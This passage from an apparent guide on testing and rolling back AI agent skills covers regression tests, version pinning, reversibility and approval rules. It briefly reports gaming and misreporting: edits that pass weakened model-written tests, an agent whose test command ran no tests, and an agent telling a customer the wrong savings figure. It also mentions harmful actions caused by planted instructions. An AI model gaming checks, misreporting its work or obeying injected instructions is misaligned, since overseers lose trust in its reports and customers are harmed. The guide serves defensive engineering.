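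In a separate comparison, Qwen's edits passed the first check after 63 of 64 steps with the labels and after 44 without them. For the model GLM-5.2, the figures were 55 and 49. After a simple automatic repair, all the edits were correct with or without the labels. The labels therefore reduced the number of repairs, partly because the models produced fewer malformed edits, but did not change the final result.

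Replay caught errors that the dependency check missed. Yuan and colleagues created 15 faulty updates to a shop's tool interface. The dependency check rejected 12 of them, and replay rejected all 15. Running the dependency check first cut the number of replay runs from 32 to 8 without changing any decision, so a team can use it to reduce replay runs but still needs replay.

These experiments are small. The benchmark has 385 planned test designs, but Yuan and colleagues had run and validated only 19 conditions. In the four sequences, the description of each change fully determined the right answer, and a simple program could produce all 64 correct records without an AI model. A real notice such as "we have updated our refund process" leaves more to interpret. The checks in those sequences also covered only stored fields, not complete conversations. In a separate test, an agent carried out the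 right database actions but told the customer they had saved $38.32 instead of $41.64.

### When a skill needs a new test

Any edit to the instructions needs a test, and so do some changes that leave the skill's text alone. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) recommends keeping representative tasks and running them again when the skill or its execution setup changes. For the shop, that could mean the following:

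| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The skill's instructions or scripts | Test the affected and protected requests |
| The model or the harness | Repeat the whole test, with and without the skill |
| A tool, website or policy that the skill relies on | Update the expected answers and test tools, then test the skill |
| Another installed skill | Check that the agent still opens the right one |
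| A value that the procedure does not use | No test |

A skill's test result in one harness is a poor guide to how it will do in another. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) compared a long and a short version of a skill for dividing a company's revenue among its applications. With GPT-5.6-Sol in Claude Code, the short version passed 1.2 percentage points more of the paper's checks than the long one, but in Codex it passed 12.9 points fewer. A team that tested the short version only in Claude Code would have missed this drop.

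Some changes arrive without notice, so the shop also needs to check its assumptions on a schedule. About 2.4 of the ten facts behind the refund skill in the earlier example would change in a year. A wrong fact would stay live for an average of 15 days with a monthly check that catches every change, or half a day with a daily one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends several checks that are simple enough to automate, such as confirming that file locations exist and running the listed commands in a clean environment.

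### What the new test must include

The expected answers have to be current. Vo and colleagues recalculate them for every run from the same live systems that the skill uses. For one of their two skills, fixed answers would have put at least one value outside the permitted range in 80 of 120 runs. The shop can take the returns deadline from its policy database each time it runs the test. Otherwise, a skill that correctly applies the new 14-day rule would fail a test that still expects 30 days.

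Testing a repaired skill takes far fewer affected requests than protected ones. After the deadline changes, the old skill gets every request between day 15 and day 30 wrong. If the repaired skill handles 20 such requests correctly, the shop can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 14% of them, which is a clear improvement. To show with the same confidence that the edit breaks fewer than 1% of protected requests, the shop needs about 300 that the old skill reliably solves, and the repaired skill has to solve them all (by the rule of three). The affected group should also include requests on days 14 and 15, where a small mistake in the new rule would show up.

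The tests have to stay the same while a model repairs the skill. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) attached a small set of tests, eight by default, to each skill and ran them on every proposed edit. Performance on older tasks fell after 9% of accepted repairs when the tests stayed fixed, and after 24% when a model wrote new tests for each edit. The rate was higher with new tests because a faulty edit could pass easier tests or influence what they covered.

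The tests need updating between repairs. By the end of the experiment, a set that never changed covered 71% of older tasks, compared with 86% for a set renewed every 50 rounds. Coverage matters because performance fell on covered tasks after 4% of accepted edits, and on other tasks after 18%.

The test should also examine how the agent reached its answer. Vo and colleagues ran their two skills 240 times, and 175 runs ended with the right figures. In 162 of those, the agent still departed from the expected procedure, for example by using data without first reading it back from the database. Many of these departures may be harmless, since some broke rules the researchers had written too strictly. But in the pyflow experiment, only a check of the steps would have shown that the agent's test command ran no tests.

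Sandbox tests are weakest for actions that nobody can reverse. On Yi and colleagues' set of good and harmful edits, their method detected the harmful ones with an F1 of 0.90, but only 0.61 for edits involving irreversible actions. The share of faults it caught also fell when several skills changed together, from 71% to 52% for groups of five. The shop should therefore edit the refund skill without changing other skills at the same time, and have staff approve the first live refunds even if the skill has passed every test.

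## What does it take to undo a skill that turns out to be harmful?

Suppose the support shop discovers that its new refund skill sometimes makes the agent email one customer's address to another. The shop can restore the old skill within minutes, because a skill is a text file, but it can't take back the addresses already sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction between an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, and the outside world, where only some changes are reversible.

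### Restoring the earlier version

The old skill worked with a particular model, harness and set of tools, so the shop has to record all of these when it releases a skill and check them when it restores an earlier one.

| What to record | What can go wrong if only SKILL.md goes back |
|---|---|
| Scripts and reference files | The old instructions run a new script that expects different inputs |
| Model version | The old skill lacks a reminder that the new model needs |
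| Harness and its settings | The old skill relies on a script that the harness no longer runs |
| Tool definitions | The old skill gives amounts in dollars to a tool that expects cents |
| Permissions | A refund limit that the team raised for the new skill stays high |

A single optimiser run can change more than the skills. Microsoft's agent optimiser, for example, can also change the tool descriptions and the model. Restoring only the skill afterwards would give the shop a combination that nobody has tested.

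Version records make it easier to undo a harmful skill. Microsoft's Skill Optimization, which learns skills from traces, saves each accepted skill as a new version that nobody can edit. Komma and colleagues write that the tool never attaches a skill to a live agent by itself, and that the developer can return to the previous version.

Microsoft's *Use skills in Foundry (preview)* explains that each skill in the company's skill store has a default version, and that a rollback makes a different version the default without a new upload. The rollback affects only agents that follow the default. An agent pinned to a specific version stays on that version, and an agent with a downloaded copy keeps it until someone replaces the file.

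Even versions that nobody can edit can be deleted. In Microsoft's store, one command for replacing a skill with a new package first deletes the skill and all its versions. OpenAI's *Versions*, a reference page for its skill store, also lists a command for deleting a version. The shop should keep a copy of every released skill outside the store.

*Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) demonstrates a rollback with an Anthropic agent that routes support tickets to teams. A new rule sent every ticket that mentioned API usage to the platform team, and correctly routed billing tickets fell from 4 out of 5 to 2 out of 5. Going back to version 1 restored the score to 4 out of 5 without a new deployment. Five tickets are too few to prove much, but the rule plausibly caused the drop, since customers often mention usage when they ask about a bill.

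Nowicki recommends that live systems always request a specific version number, and that a team review any change to that number. Otherwise, a new version goes live with the next session. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* similarly advises teams to pin the current version of a hosted agent before creating a candidate. Its hosted agents use the latest version by default, so users may otherwise reach the candidate before anyone has tested it.

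### Why harm can continue after a rollback

The old skill may be out of date. In the earlier example of a skill that relies on ten facts, there is about a 55% chance that all ten still hold after three months. The shop should keep checking the old skill's facts for as long as it might need to restore that skill. If the old skill is wrong, the shop may do better to remove the harmful rule from the new skill, or to send refund requests to staff for a few hours.

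A rollback also has to deal with sessions that have already started. Microsoft's sample hosted agent reads its skill files at the start of a session, so changing a file doesn't affect conversations under way. Even an agent that loads skills on demand may already have the harmful instructions in its context. According to Microsoft's *get session* reference page, the platform records which agent version each session uses. The shop can use such records to find the affected sessions, and the rollback isn't complete until it has ended them or passed them to staff.

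The agent may also have saved notes while using the harmful skill. A note such as "this customer gets refunds without an order number" could affect the customer's next conversation, even after staff restore the old skill. Microsoft (2026) has added controls that make stored memories expire, but a note with a 30-day limit could still do harm for a month. If the agent labels each note with the skill version in use, staff can find and review the suspect ones.

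It is sometimes better to keep some notes than to delete them all. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, but keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent can avoid repeating it. Choosing what to keep is difficult. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that a rollback may make a note about the state of the environment false. The note "I have already refunded this order" may no longer be true after a rollback, even if "The refund tool rejects amounts over 100 dollars" still is.

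### Which actions the shop can undo

The agent's actions fall into three groups.

| Kind of action | Example | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An unsent draft, or a wrong label on an order | Restore the earlier text or label |
| Compensable | A wrong charge | Pay the money back and apologise |
| Irreversible | An address sent to the wrong customer | Warn the person affected and limit further harm |

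*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an action fully reversible. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Charging a customer by mistake fails the last condition, because the customer may have missed a rent payment before the money came back.

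They also rated 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change or disclose something, they rated 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 (15%) as fully reversible, judging each tool by its most serious effect. These ratings are uncertain. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. Only 75 of the reviewer's ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more severe.

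Even a draft may be hard to recover. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text from a formatted editor.

Restoring an earlier state can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file before a second writer changed it. Restoring the whole saved file erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions kept that work every time, but where both edits affected the same line, it left the agent's edit for a person to sort out. If the shop's agent enters a wrong address and the customer later adds a phone number to the same record, the shop should correct only the address.

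### Precautions and what they cost

The shop can reduce the number of actions that it can't undo, though each precaution has a price.

| Precaution | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Preview: the customer confirms the action first | An extra message | Mistakes in the customer's favour |
| Delay: the system holds each refund or email for two hours | Slower service | Faults found after two hours |
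| Spending limit | Staff handle larger refunds | Disclosures, and many small losses |
| Human approval | Staff time and waiting | Mistakes that the reviewer overlooks |
| Compensating transaction | Code for each tool, and staff time for exceptions | Harm that money can't repair |

The shop receives about 10,000 refund disputes a day. Approving every one, at one minute each, would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time staff. If only 5% of disputes involved large refunds and the shop reviewed only those, one person could do it.

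Requiring fewer approvals lets more harmful actions through. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rule that covered only severe actions would have required about 0.9 approvals per ordinary task and stopped 9 of 29 harmful actions caused by planted instructions. A broader rule would have stopped all 29 but required about 1.6 approvals per task. Eleven of those 29 cases depended on treating web requests as a possible way for data to leak. The recordings can't show whether people would have made the right decision when asked.

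A compensating transaction is a second action that offsets the first, such as a new payment that corrects a short refund. The saga pattern, which comes from database research in the 1980s, pairs each step with a compensating transaction. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this pattern to agents by keeping a log of completed actions. If a task fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the system compensates for the logged actions, starting with those that depend on others. For example, if the agent granted a refund and then ordered a courier to collect the goods, the system would cancel the courier before reversing the refund.

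*POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems that work in similar ways. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a task, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that works back through a list of completed actions. *POLAR* objects that people can check these systems' rollbacks only after the actions have happened. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation in advance for any action that has no compensating action. It adds that undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with other agents that have acted on the same data.

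### How well agents recover

An agent that tries to correct a mistake can make another one. Suppose it sends a customer the 5 dollars missing from a refund. The payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent sends the money again, the customer gets 10 dollars instead of 5.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 12 simulated business workflows, including payments and database changes. Each task ran once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The table shows what happened when the agent's software simply retried the failed step.

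| Model | Tasks completed normally | Of those, also completed after a lost confirmation | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 21% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77% | 22% | 51% |

Most of the problem was in the tools. When every tool used reference numbers to detect and skip repeated requests, the two models together recovered in 97% of cases, with no duplicates. The shop can make corrections much safer by giving each refund a reference number that its payment system checks.

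Half-finished actions were harder to recover from. On four workflows where a fault interrupted a change partway through, simple retries never succeeded. Checking the current state before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26%, but all the recoveries came from one workflow. In another, the check detected the problem, but the agent had no permitted way to repair it.

These tests cover one failed step in a simulated system. Cleaning up after a harmful skill may involve hundreds of customers over several days, and the shop must first find them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers. Most of those systems don't record which later decisions depended on bad stored information, so a team can't list what needs repair.

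### How many errors occur before a rollback

At 50,000 requests a day, a skill that makes an irreversible error on 0.1% of requests makes 50 a day, or about two an hour. If $\lambda$ is the number of errors per hour at full traffic, $f$ the share of traffic with the new skill, $T_d$ the time until someone detects the fault and $T_r$ the time from detection until the last session stops using the skill, the expected number of errors is

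$$N=\lambda f\,(T_d+T_r).$$

| Time to detect | Time to roll back | Errors at full traffic | Errors with a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 52 | 0.5 |
| 10 days | 5 minutes | 500 | 5 |
| 10 days | 24 hours | 550 | 5.5 |

Ten days is a realistic detection time for a rare error, because staff who read 100 random traces a day would come across a 1-in-1,000 error about once every ten days. (With a 1% canary, they would have to sample the canary's own traces to find it that quickly.) A faster rollback prevents about 50 errors whether detection takes an hour or ten days. That is nearly all of the errors in the first case but less than a tenth in the second, where better monitoring would help much more.

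### Rehearsing the rollback and setting its trigger

A rehearsal shows whether the old version still runs and how long $T_r$ really is. The shop could move a small group of test accounts back to the old skill, with today's tools and permissions, and run its must-pass cases. It should also time how long the switch takes to reach every agent, including those with downloaded copies. paddo points out that switching back doesn't help if the old version reads a database column that someone has since deleted. paddo also notes that a team has to build an off-switch before an incident, because adding one during an outage requires the deployment the team is trying to avoid.

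The team should set the trigger for a rollback in advance, as with the criteria for a canary, because after weeks of work on a skill it may explain away the first bad results. Suppose the old skill leads to about five privacy complaints a day and the new one leads to 50. If the shop rolls back as soon as it counts 12 in one day, it will do so after about six hours at the higher rate. At the old rate, chance variation would trigger a rollback about twice a year. Those false alarms do little harm if the old skill still works. For errors that should never happen, one confirmed case may be enough.

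Whoever has the authority to stop a release must also be reachable at night and at weekends, or waiting for a decision could take longer than the switch itself.

### Does easy rollback make testing unnecessary?

Stripe's experience suggests that releasing quickly and relying on rollback can work when automatic checks catch the faults. As paddo recounts, the company released new versions of its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them because they failed such checks, while reliability stayed above 99.999%. But a skill that produces polite, wrong answers may pass these checks for weeks, and a rollback doesn't recover anything the agent has already disclosed.

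Like a slow release, testing leaves about 1,000 problems unsolved for each day of delay if the new skill is 2 points better. Suppose one release in ten contains the address fault and the shop takes ten days to notice it. Releasing without a test would then cause an average of 50 disclosures per release. A one-day test that always caught the fault would be worthwhile if preventing one disclosure mattered more than solving about 20 ordinary problems.

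A random test of 300 requests would catch such a rare fault only about a quarter of the time, which raises that figure to nearly 80 problems. Requests written to provoke a disclosure would probably catch it more often. For a skill that only drafts replies for staff to check, preventing an error is worth much less, and a quick rollback may justify a much shorter test.
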